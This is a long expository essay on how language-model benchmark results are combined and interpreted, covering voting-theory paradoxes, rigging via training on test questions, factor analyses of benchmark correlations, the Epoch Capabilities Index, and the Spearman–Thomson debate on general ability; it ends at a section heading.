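Model P beats model Q on six of nine benchmarks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five. Whichever model we rank first, another beats it on most of the benchmarks. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

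The Borda count does give a ranking here, with 10 points each for P and Q and 7 for R. But Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, use the same nine orders to show a different problem. They add a fourth model that finishes directly below Q on every benchmark. Q then leads P by 19 points to 16, although neither model's benchmark scores have changed. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for P, a slip that doesn't affect the order.) If the fourth model had finished directly below P every time instead, P would have led by 19 to 13.

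We would expect a slightly weaker version of a model to always finish just below it, so a developer could raise the model's win rate by entering weaker versions as well. This is a practical concern on a site like the Open LLM Leaderboard, where so many entries were variants of a few base models.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every voting rule that takes in only rankings and combines them into one has some defect of this sort. The table below gives his conditions as they apply to benchmarks. Each rule in the last column breaks the condition in its row and meets the other three.

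| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whatever orders the models finish in, the result is a ranking without cycles | Pairwise majority |
| Unanimity | If X beats Y on every benchmark, X ranks above Y overall | Alphabetical order |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The overall order of X and Y depends only on which of the two does better on each benchmark | Borda count, mean win rate |
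| No dictator | No single benchmark always decides the overall order | Ranking by MMLU alone |

With three or more models and at least two benchmarks, no rule can meet all four conditions.

The theorem is about what a rule can guarantee for every possible set of rankings, so a rule that breaks a condition on some of them may still work well on the results testers actually get. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025) proposes measuring how badly a rule breaks the conditions on a particular set of rankings, instead of only whether it breaks them.

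The theorem doesn't apply to averages because they use the sizes of the scores. Two models' order by plain average depends only on their own scores, so adding a third model can't reverse it. Correcting for chance doesn't change this, since a test's chance level is the same for every model.

But averaging assumes that a point on one test can make up for a point on another. Zhang and Hardt compare this to an old dispute in economics about whether one person's gain in happiness can make up for another's loss. Standardising the scores avoids treating raw points as equal, but adding a model then changes the spread of scores and can reverse the order of two others.

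### Diverse tasks and stable rankings

Zhang and Hardt also measured how unstable existing leaderboards are. They studied seven that average scores, including GLUE, SuperGLUE, MMLU and the first Open LLM Leaderboard, and eleven that use win rates. For each, they calculated a diversity score, which is 0 if every task ranks the models the same way and 1 if the rankings are no more alike than random ones.

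To test the averages, Zhang and Hardt replaced some of the correct answers in a task with random ones. If a share α of the answers remains intact, a gap of d points between two models shrinks to about αd, and the models keep the same order on that task. But the task now has less influence on the average, as if its weight had been multiplied by α. Zhang and Hardt searched for the combination of such changes that would disturb the overall ranking most.

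Among the top 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had a diversity of 0.82, the worst combination reversed 54% of pairs. One model moved 86% of the length of the table. On GLUE, with a diversity of 0.16, the worst combination reversed 11% of pairs. Across all the averaged benchmarks, including artificial ones for comparison, the correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96.

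For the win-rate leaderboards, Zhang and Hardt ranked only the top fifth of the models, then added whichever remaining models would change that order most. On more than half of the leaderboards, at least one top model moved by at least half the length of the list. The correlation with diversity was weaker, at 0.61, perhaps partly because they had to estimate some missing scores.

Zhang and Hardt conclude that a benchmark can gain diversity only by giving up stability. To some extent this has to be true, because if all the tasks put the models in the same order, no choice of weights can change the result. The size of the changes is more informative, but "irrelevant" is too mild a word for the alterations they used to produce them. The search could randomise about 99% of a task's answers, which nearly deletes the task. When at least half the answers in every task had to stay intact, the share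 of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%, though one model still moved 45% of the length of the table.

The diversity score also can't separate real differences in ability from noise. A benchmark of random scores gets the highest diversity. A leaderboard may look diverse because its tasks test different skills, or because its leading models are so close that chance decides their order on each task. Diversity justifies a loss of stability only in the first case.

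### When the voters are accuracy and speed

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply the same theory to a different set of voters. In their study the voters are metrics, such as accuracy, speed and length of output, and there is a separate election for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. The data come from HELM. In formal logic, three models had these results:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
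|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 49% | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40% | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Shorter times and outputs count as better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and output length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and output length, so the pairwise comparisons form a cycle.

Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Cycles are less common than this suggests, because the search covered every set of three metrics out of six and every trio of models. With 22 models, that gave about 30,000 chances to find a cycle in each subject. In a broader test, they combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, most of which included several measures of accuracy. Pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings of the same size. The figure was 80.8%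 when one accuracy metric was combined with both time and length.

They also looked for reversals under the Borda count. For each subject, they ranked the 15 most accurate models by accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, at least one of the 105 pairs among the original 15 changed order. In high school world history, the added model was Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so Opus lost a place on time and GPT-3.5 didn't. Opus fell from third overall to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5.

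Some patterns in the rankings rule out cycles. The best known is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black studied in 1948. Rankings are single-peaked if we can arrange the models along a single line so that, on every metric, models rank lower the further they are from the top-ranked model on either side. The line might run from small models to large ones, with small models ranking higher on speed and large ones on accuracy.

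On the questions about human aging, the newer GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and the older GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. These three rankings are single-peaked if the models are arranged in a line with the older GPT-4 in the middle. The older GPT-4 then beats each of the others on two of the three measures. It beats the newer GPT-4 on time and length, and GPT-3.5 on accuracy and length.

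When the number of metrics is odd, the middle favourite beats every other model in a majority vote. A majority of the metrics have favourites in the middle or to the right, and they all rank the middle favourite above any model to its left. The same argument works for models to its right. We can rank the remaining models by removing the winner and repeating the process. The formal logic results don't fit on any such line, because the middle model of three can never come last, and each of those three models came last on one of the metrics.

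Two other patterns in the rankings rule out cycles. In the first, any set of models can be split into two groups so that every metric ranks one whole group above the other, though the metrics may differ on which group is better. This pattern again rules out cycles only if the number of metrics is odd. In the second, no two metrics disagree about more than one pair of models.

In 46.5% of the combinations that Gordienko and colleagues tried, at least one of the three structures held in all 57 subjects. When all the metrics measured accuracy, single-peakedness alone held in all 57 subjects in 411 of 415 combinations. But those metrics differed only in how strictly they matched a model's answer to the correct one, so the guarantees applied most often where there was hardly any disagreement for a voting rule to resolve.

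The conditions are sufficient for a consistent majority ranking, but not necessary. On OpenML, a collection of datasets for older kinds of machine learning, only 4 of 80 datasets met any of them, yet 40 gave such a ranking. On another 21, one model beat all the others, though some of those others formed a cycle. When no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend publishing a shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it. This seems better than forcing a ranking, particularly when the metrics are as different as accuracy and speed and the choice depends on what the user needs.

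### How many tasks would a cheat have to train on?

Voting rules may also make leaderboards harder to rig. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) again treats tasks as voters. A developer cheats by training a model on the test questions for some of the tasks, which corresponds in election theory to bribing some voters to rank one candidate higher.

Finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under the Borda count and the mean win rate, so no known method does it quickly in every case. This difficulty offers little protection in practice, because standard optimisation software found exact answers for both benchmarks in the study.

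For each model, Gordienko and colleagues calculated the smallest number of tasks it would have to be trained on to rank first. They assumed that training on a task raises the model's score on that task to 100% and doesn't change its other scores. The table gives the median across 4,507 models for BIG-Bench Hard and 22 models for MMLU.

| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
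| Mean score | 13 | 16 |
| Median score | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

A hypothetical example shows why win rates make it much harder to catch the leader by training on the test tasks. Suppose the leader scores 70% on each of 24 tasks, which puts it ahead of 95% of the field, while a middling model scores 40% and is ahead of half the field. If the middling model trains on a task and gets a perfect score, it beats the leader by 30 points there, which offsets one task where it trails by 30. It therefore has to train on 12 tasks to match the leader's average score. By win rate, a perfect score puts it only 5 points ahead, because the leader already beats nearly everyone, and it trails by 45 points on each untrained task. It needs nine trained tasks to offset each untrained one, so it has to train on 22 to catch up.

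However, the median describes a mediocre model, and a developer with a strong model has more reason to cheat. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%), including the existing leader, could come first by average score after training on at most five subjects. By win rate, only the leader could (5%). On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks would be enough for about 44 models to come first by average score, 22 by win rate and 15 by pairwise majority. Near the top, win rates are therefore still harder to rig than averages, and on BIG-Bench Hard pairwise majority is the hardest of the three.

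Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions favour a developer who cheats, since training on leaked questions may raise a score only partly and may harm performance on other tasks. The study also keeps the list of competing models fixed, so it leaves out what may be the easiest way to rig a win rate. A developer could enter weaker versions of its model without training on any test questions.

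### What ranks throw away

A rank shows that one model beat another but not by how much. On a nearly saturated test of 1,000 questions, a lead of 0.1 points is a single question and could easily be luck. Pairwise majority voting still gives it the same weight as a 40-point lead on another test. Adding more nearly saturated tests would add votes decided largely by chance.

Win rates reflect the size of a gap between two scores only through the number of models that fall within it, so a model gains more by passing many competitors than by passing one. Model A from the previous section beats model B on four tests out of five, yet B would have the higher win rate if four new models scored between them on GSM8K and on no other test. On a leaderboard with thousands of entries, an improvement of half a point may move a model past hundreds of others in the middle of the field but past none at the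 top.

As Gordienko and colleagues recount, HELM adopted the mean win rate because its scenarios used different metrics, and averaging numbers on unrelated scales made little sense. In 2025 a newer leaderboard in the series, HELM Capabilities, used mean scores instead. Its makers were concerned that win rates depend on which models are compared and exaggerate small differences in score.

When all the tests report a percentage of correct answers, the mean score seems the better choice. It preserves the size of each lead, and adding new models doesn't change the order of the existing ones. Averages are more vulnerable to cheating than ranks are, but testers can reduce that risk by keeping the questions private. No similar precaution restores the information that ranks leave out. Ranks are more useful for combining accuracy with speed or price, because there is no natural way to convert between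 the units.

Pairwise majority is also a good check on an average. For any two models, it shows whether the one with the higher average leads on most of the tests or ranks higher because of a few large wins, and the result doesn't depend on which other models are included. Cycles may be rare among the top models, where they would matter most. On both MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, Gordienko and colleagues found one model that beat each of the others on a majority of the tasks.

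## Do the scores move together closely enough for one number?

The choice between averages, win rates and majority votes matters only because benchmarks rank models differently. To measure how closely benchmarks agree, researchers have used methods that psychologists developed for human intelligence tests, with models in place of people.

### Correlation between two tests

The correlation between two tests, written r, measures how closely their scores rise and fall together across a set of models. To calculate it, we standardise the scores on each test, multiply each model's two standardised scores together, and average the products. A correlation of 1 means the scores lie on a rising straight line, −1 means they lie on a falling one, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.

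Suppose four models score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on MMLU and 10, 40, 30 and 60 on GSM8K. The correlation is 0.87, mainly because the weakest and strongest models are far apart on both tests. But the two middle models rank in opposite order on the two tests. Scores can correlate highly across a wide range of models even when the order of similar models depends on the test.

### The first component

Twelve tests have 66 correlations between them, which is too many to take in at once. Principal component analysis condenses them by looking for weighted sums of the standardised scores:

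component = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_Kz_K

Here z is a model's standardised score on a test and w is the weight of that test. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise we could increase the variance of the sum by raising the weights. The first component uses the weights that give the sum the largest possible variance across the models. Each later component has the largest variance of any sum that is uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so K tests have a total variance of K, and the variances of the components add up to this total.

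In the simplest case, every pair of tests has the same correlation r. The best weights are then equal, at 1/√K each. The variance of the sum contains K variances of 1 and K(K − 1) covariances of r, all divided by K, which comes to 1 + (K − 1)r. As a share of the total variance, this is:

share of first component = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.8, the first principal component accounts for 4.2/5, or 84%, of the variance, and the other four account for 4% each. If the correlations are 0.5, the first component accounts for 60%. Even if the five tests were completely unrelated, it would account for 20%, so its share means little without the number of tests.

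When the first component weights all benchmarks equally, it is the average of the standardised scores on a different scale. A large first component is therefore the main statistical argument for publishing an average. When the correlations differ from pair to pair, the best weights differ too. Putting the mean correlation into the formula then gives a lower bound on the first component's share of the variance, because the best weights capture at least as much variance as equal ones.

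### Factor analysis

Principal component analysis only summarises the scores. Factor analysis assumes that something unobserved produces them. With one factor, a model's standardised score on a test is:

z = λf + e

The model's level on the factor is f, and λ is the test's loading, which shows how strongly its scores are related to the factor. The last term, e, covers everything specific to that test, including its subject matter, answer format and noise. If the e terms of two tests are unrelated, the correlation between the tests is the product of their loadings.

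When every correlation is 0.8, every loading is √0.8, or 0.89, and the factor accounts for 80% of the variance. The first component accounted for 84% because it also included some of the variance specific to each test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) explains that treating components as capabilities assumes that tests have no errors of their own. If a model loses points because of a benchmark's odd output format, factor analysis can attribute that loss to the benchmark, whereas a component counts it as a lack of capability.

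A factor that affects scores on all the tests is called a general factor. When researchers fit several factors, they usually rotate them, which means redefining them so that each test loads mainly on one. Rotation spreads the variance more evenly, so the first rotated factor accounts for less of it than the first component would. A bifactor model keeps the general factor and adds narrower ones for particular tests or groups of tests.

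One way to decide how many factors to keep is Kaiser's rule, which keeps every component with a variance above 1, the amount a single test contributes. Another is parallel analysis, which generates random scores for the same number of models and tests and keeps only the components with more variance than those in the random data.

### Three factors in 2023, one large one in 2024

An early study found that language models' abilities were not all of a piece. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, used HELM results for 29 models on 27 tasks. The tasks had a mean correlation of 0.56, and three rotated factors accounted for 82% of the variance:

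| Factor | Share of variance | Examples of tasks, with loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 33% | Summarising BBC articles (0.91), HellaSwag (0.88), recalling facts in WikiFact (0.82) |
| Language modelling | 31% | Predicting the text of tweets (1.00) and of international English (0.90) |
| Reasoning | 17% | GSM8K (0.96), MATH (0.86) |

Factual recall belonged to the comprehension factor, while mathematics formed the core of the reasoning factor. MMLU loaded on both comprehension (0.45) and reasoning (0.64), which fits its mixture of factual and mathematical subjects. The two factors correlated at 0.51, so models that were good at one tended to be good at the other.

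The evidence for exactly three factors is weak. The three-factor model scored 0.70 on a common index of how well a factor model reproduces the data, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with so few language models, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples. This produced three similar factors, but it used the same 29 language models.

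Ilić and Gignac used far more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). They started with 3,862 entries on Hugging Face's first leaderboard and removed near-copies until 591 remained. They assembled twelve tests, nine from MMLU questions and the other three from HellaSwag, WinoGrande and GSM8K. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73. In people, cognitive tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50.

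The researchers had expected four groups of abilities: on-the-spot reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. These came from the theory of human intelligence that later supplied the domains of the AGI score. The four-factor model failed, producing impossible negative variances for two of the groups. Parallel analysis suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model also fitted poorly. A bifactor model did fit, with a general factor, a narrower factor for the knowledge and reading tests, and three extra links between pairs of very similar tests.

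The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Its highest loading, 0.96, was for a mixture of statistics, algebra and econometrics questions. The knowledge and reading tests had a mean loading of 0.50 on their own factor, so they shared variance that the general factor didn't explain.

The list of tests helps explain why the general factor was so strong. Ilić and Gignac point out that it contained no spatial tests, which are a standard part of human intelligence batteries. The three specialised-knowledge tests, on ethics and law, health, and miscellaneous subjects, correlated at 0.98 to 0.99, so they were close to one test counted three times. But the name of a subject is evidently a poor guide to which scores will move together. The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics subject. Each set had about 50 questions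 or fewer, but their measured reliability was high enough that noise alone can't explain such a low correlation.

### Newer models, harder tests

Later analyses with newer models have mostly found one factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, used Artificial Analysis' scores for 156 models on ten benchmarks, which covered areas including programming, competition mathematics, long documents and command-line tasks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. GPQA Diamond, a selection of the hardest GPQA questions, had the highest loading at 0.94. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, had the lowest at 0.77, which means it still shared 59% of its variance with the factor.

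*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used the same company's leaderboard as of July 2026. Twelve benchmarks had scores for 96 configurations, each a single model at one reasoning setting. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis again kept only one factor. Both studies rely on the same tester and many of the same benchmarks, so their findings are not fully independent.

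Zhu also tested how well each benchmark's scores could be predicted from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or tasks that require a model to use tools, a plain mean of the other eleven explained 77% of the variance in scores, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors also did better for seven of the other eight benchmarks. These results come from linear prediction methods. The plain mean did better with methods based on decision trees, but those methods predicted the four work benchmarks less accurately overall.

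The improvement is small, but it suggests that parallel analysis missed something. Parallel analysis can miss a real component when the first component is very large. With twelve tests, the total variance is 12, and the first component accounted for 9.53 of it, leaving 2.47 for the other eleven, an average of 0.22 each. The second had 0.91, about four times that average, but it needed to exceed 1.57, the threshold set by random data. That threshold is higher because random scores have no dominant first component, which leaves much more variance for the second.

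### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI's index takes a single dimension as its starting point. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out its formula:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise with capability. It is larger when the benchmark's tasks are more similar in difficulty.

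On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, a model with a capability of 2 should score 50%, one at 2.5 should score 82%, and one at 3 should score 95%. A half-unit gain in capability therefore adds 32 points in the middle of the curve but 13 points near the top. An ordinary average would treat the second improvement as much smaller, but the index counts both as equal.

A program estimates C, D and α together. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, that means 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. The program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimize the total squared difference between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty for extreme values.

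The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by assigning WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index rescales these values to make them easier to read.

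Zero on the scale corresponds to a score of 50% on WinoGrande, which is also the expected score from guessing between its two options. The basic formula doesn't account for guessing, so it fits multiple-choice tests badly at the low end, where real scores level off at chance but predicted scores keep falling towards zero.

### What happens when a score is missing

The 179 models and 38 benchmarks make 6,802 possible scores, but only 1,324, about a fifth, were available. The program adds up the errors for only those 1,324.

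The formula can compare models that took different benchmarks because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. Suppose model X has taken only an easy benchmark, with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 2, and scored 88%. Model Y has taken only a hard one, with a difficulty of 3 and the same slope, and scored 27%. The formula gives X a capability of 2.0 and Y 2.5, so Y ranks higher despite its much lower percentage.

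The comparison depends on other models that were tested on both benchmarks, or that connect them through a chain of shared tests, because we can tell from their scores how much harder one benchmark is than the other. Ho and colleagues therefore dropped models with three or fewer scores. The method also assumes that the missing scores would have followed the same curve as the available ones. If a developer publishes only its model's unusually good results, the index will overrate the model.

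A new benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate when almost every model scores near zero, because the data lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high. Duplicate benchmarks also distort the index, as they do an ordinary average. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

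### Where the index predicts badly

A residual is the difference between a model's actual score and the score the formula predicts. If one number described each model perfectly, residuals would contain only noise. The index explained an average of 81% of the variance for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25.

The largest prediction errors that Ho and colleagues describe differ by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real bugs in open-source software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. This is probably because Anthropic concentrated more on coding and Google more on images.

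In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham looked for such patterns by running a principal component analysis on the same scores. He kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight results. The first component explained about half the variance. Its largest weights were positive, with GPQA Diamond the highest at 0.30.

The second component was only slightly larger than random data would produce. It had positive weights on tests of office work, computer use and the factory-building game Factorio, and negative weights on tests of video and visual physics and on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, which is how the component got its name.

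A component this close to the noise would normally deserve little attention. The residuals make it somewhat more credible because they show a similar split between Claude's strength in coding and its weakness with images. But the residuals came from largely the same data, so they can't confirm the pattern independently.

### Why the studies count different numbers of factors

Putting the results on the same scale removes part of the disagreement. The table gives the share of variance explained by the first component in each study. For the first two studies, this is the minimum implied by the mean correlation, and for Haznitrama and colleagues it is an estimate from the loadings.

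| Study | Models | Tests | First component | Factors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | At least 58% | Three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | At least 75% | One general, one narrower |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | From 2023 onwards | About 50% | One, with a borderline second |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | About 77% | One |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% | One |

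Burnell and colleagues' data have a large first component, as do the data in the later studies. The 33% they report for their largest factor is its share of the variance after rotation, so it does not contradict those studies.

The remaining differences have several causes, one of which is that the studies used different tests. Burnell and colleagues included four tests of how well a model handles ordinary text, and these formed their own factor. The other studies had no such tests, so they could not have found that factor. Ilić and Gignac took most of their tests from one benchmark with one format, which raises correlations. Epoch AI's collection includes video, games and computer use, so models can differ in more ways.

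The range of models matters at least as much. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 2 across a field of models, and the part of each score specific to its test has a standard deviation of 1. Any two tests will then correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. If we keep only models of similar strength, so that general ability has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation falls to 1/2. With five tests, the first component's share of the variance falls from 84% to 60%, even though the tests and the remaining models are the same. The models in Burnell and colleagues' sample ranged from 410 million to 530 billion parameters. Someone choosing between three leading models is comparing a far narrower range, so the scores will probably correlate less than these studies suggest.

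The many near-copies on Hugging Face's leaderboard could also distort the results, but they made little difference in Ilić and Gignac's data. The two researchers repeated the analysis with fewer variants removed, using 1,599 and 2,415 models, and got much the same results.

Filling in missing scores can also affect the result. Burnham estimated each one from the five most similar models. Because such estimates follow the pattern of the existing scores, they tend to strengthen it. But if those models aren't very similar, the estimates are poor and weaken the correlations, so the overall effect could go either way. Ho and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving gaps empty, while Zhu used only the 96 of 421 configurations that had all twelve scores.

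Small samples make all of these figures uncertain. Burnell and colleagues estimated 351 correlations from 29 models. With that many models, a measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.24 and 0.77. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the first component explains 90% of the variance, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks. It also reports a correlation of 0.04 between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, a programming test, but it included pairs of tests with as few as five models in common.

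Some rules for counting factors are stricter than others. Zhu cites a 2026 study by Maimon and colleagues that found eight factors among 60 models and 44 benchmarks, using Kaiser's rule and a target for the total variance explained. With 44 benchmarks, a component passes Kaiser's rule if it explains just over 2% of the variance. A stricter rule could easily yield fewer factors from the same scores.

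### Equal totals, different profiles

The scores move together closely enough for one number to separate weak models from strong ones, but that number is much less reliable for comparing models of similar strength, even when the first component is very large. For the five tests that all correlate at 0.8, general ability accounts for 80% of the variance in each test. If GSM8K scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier example, models' scores vary around the level their general ability predicts with a standard deviation of about 9 points. For two models with the same general ability, the gap between their GSM8K scores has a standard deviation of about 13 points.

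A component's share describes the whole field of models, so it can't rule out large differences between any particular two. Burnell and colleagues give each model's score on their three factors, where 0 is the average of the 29 models. Two of the models have almost the same total:

| Model | Comprehension | Language modelling | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | −0.11 | 1.06 | −0.01 | 0.94 |
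| Cohere xlarge (November 2022) | 0.98 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.95 |

BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model, was well above average at predicting ordinary text and about average at comprehension. Cohere's 52-billion-parameter model was the other way round. These scores come from the small sample and poorly fitting factor model described above, so differences in the second decimal place are meaningless, but a gap of about one unit on each of two factors is large. Someone who wanted a model to summarise news articles would have had good reason to prefer Cohere's, but couldn't have learned this from the total scores.

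## Does a shared factor mean there is a general ability?

A general factor summarises which scores rise and fall together, but it doesn't show why they do. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes two ways to interpret the general factor in human test scores. People may have a general ability that causes their scores, or the factor may be a consequence of the scores, as a stock market index is a consequence of share prices. The factor is calculated the same way under both interpretations.

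For language models, a shared factor has at least four possible explanations, and more than one could be true. Every test may draw on one underlying ability. Larger and newer models may do better at everything, whether or not a single ability is responsible. Models also learn from much the same web text, so one that has absorbed more of it will know more of the answers on any test. Or developers may fund work on each skill separately, and keep funding all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

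### What Spearman inferred from correlations

The psychologist Charles Spearman introduced the general factor in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). He compared 24 children's ability to distinguish sounds, weights and lights with three people's ratings of their intelligence. All nine correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.38. He took any correlation too large to be due to chance as a sign that the two measurements had something in common. His example was two people whose wealth rises and falls together because they own the same stock.

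Spearman also knew that a third factor could create or hide a correlation. In another experiment, sensory discrimination and intelligence had a correlation of −0.39, as if sharper senses went with lower intelligence. But both were strongly related to age, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.81 in opposite directions. He adjusted for age with a formula that is still in use:

adjusted r = (r_xy − r_xt × r_yt) / √((1 − r_xt²)(1 − r_yt²))

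Here x and y are the two measurements and t is age. After adjusting for age, the correlation was about +0.4. Spearman thought the data were too poor to show much except that ignoring a third factor could reverse a conclusion. For language models, the obvious candidates for t are release date and size.

### Thomson's dice

If a single factor accounts for the correlations among tests, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings on that factor. So if test A has a loading of 0.8 and test B has 0.4, A's correlation with any third test will be twice B's. Spearman treated this constant ratio as evidence of a general factor.

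Godfrey Thomson showed that many small, overlapping causes can produce almost the same pattern. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice in place of mental abilities. A "test" was a set of dice, and a boy's score was their total. Some dice counted towards more than one test. If two tests share l dice, and have m and k further dice of their own, their correlation is:

r = l / √((l + m)(l + k))

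One test had 20 dice and another had 21, and they shared five, so their correlation was 5/√420, or 0.24. The ten tests used 145 dice in all, of which 109 counted towards one test each and 36 towards several. No die counted towards more than five tests, so there was no general factor. Yet the expected correlations differed by an average of only 0.016 from those of a set of ten tests that did have one, made up of 19 dice common to them all. Thomson calculated that it would take more than a thousand test-takers to tell the two sets apart.

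He and his students then threw the 145 dice 36 times, to imitate a class of 36 boys, and applied Spearman's criterion to the results. A general factor should give a value of 1, and they got an average of 1.04. Thomson concluded that Spearman's calculations couldn't distinguish general ability from overlapping smaller abilities, not that general ability was a fiction.

Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the overlaps in advance. In later versions, Thomson left them to chance. The mind has a large number N of small elements, which he called bonds, and each test uses any given bond with a certain probability. In *A Gaggle of g's*, a history of the dispute, Tredoux (2025) derives the correlation that should result. Tests with probabilities p₁ and p₂ use about p₁N and p₂N bonds and share about p₁p₂N. Putting these numbers into the dice formula gives:

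r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √p₁ × √p₂

The correlation is again a product of two numbers, one for each test, so √p acts like a loading. Two tests that use 64% and 81% of the bonds will correlate at 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, and a factor analysis of such tests will find one general factor.

Tredoux objects that a bond that can help on any test is a piece of general ability, so Thomson has only divided Spearman's factor into small parts. This is a fair criticism of the later model, but not of the dice experiment, in which no die counted towards more than half the tests. Whether the factor comes in parts matters for language models because a developer can add some parts and leave out others, which would be impossible if there were only one ability to improve.

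### Could the parts be pieces of training text?

In a language model, the bonds might be facts, phrases and solution methods it learned from its training text. Some, such as understanding a question in English or answering with a single letter, would help on almost every benchmark. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* explains that, on Thomson's account, a test that measured only its intended ability would not correlate with other tests. Nobody has made such a test for people, and it's hard to imagine one for language models.

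Training text may also include the benchmark questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that scores reflect a mixture of memorised questions and answers, real generalisation from similar examples, and reliance on superficial wording. A model that had memorised leaked questions from many benchmarks would score well on all of them, and this would look like general ability.

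Text that all the models trained on can produce correlations between test scores only if some models absorb more of it than others. If leaked questions raised every model's score by ten points on every test, the averages would rise but the correlations would stay the same. Larger models and those trained for longer probably do absorb more, so this explanation is hard to separate from the effect of size.

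### Deep and contingent worlds

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, whose component analysis found the "Claudiness" pattern, describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated, so developers can't improve a model at one task without improving it at all the others. In the "contingent" world, there are many abilities and each takes separate work to improve, but scores still rise together because customers want versatile models and developers therefore work on all of the abilities.

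Burnham sees some support in history for both. The program AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, which fits the contingent world. Early large language models fit the deep one, because training them only to predict web text made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks.

In Thomson's model, tests correlate because they use some of the same elements. In the contingent world, tests could correlate without sharing any elements, because the same companies spent money on all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case.

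Burnham takes the Claudiness pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, is also some evidence for it. But he notes that such training might improve other skills too, so the spending alone doesn't settle the question.

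### Taking out the release date

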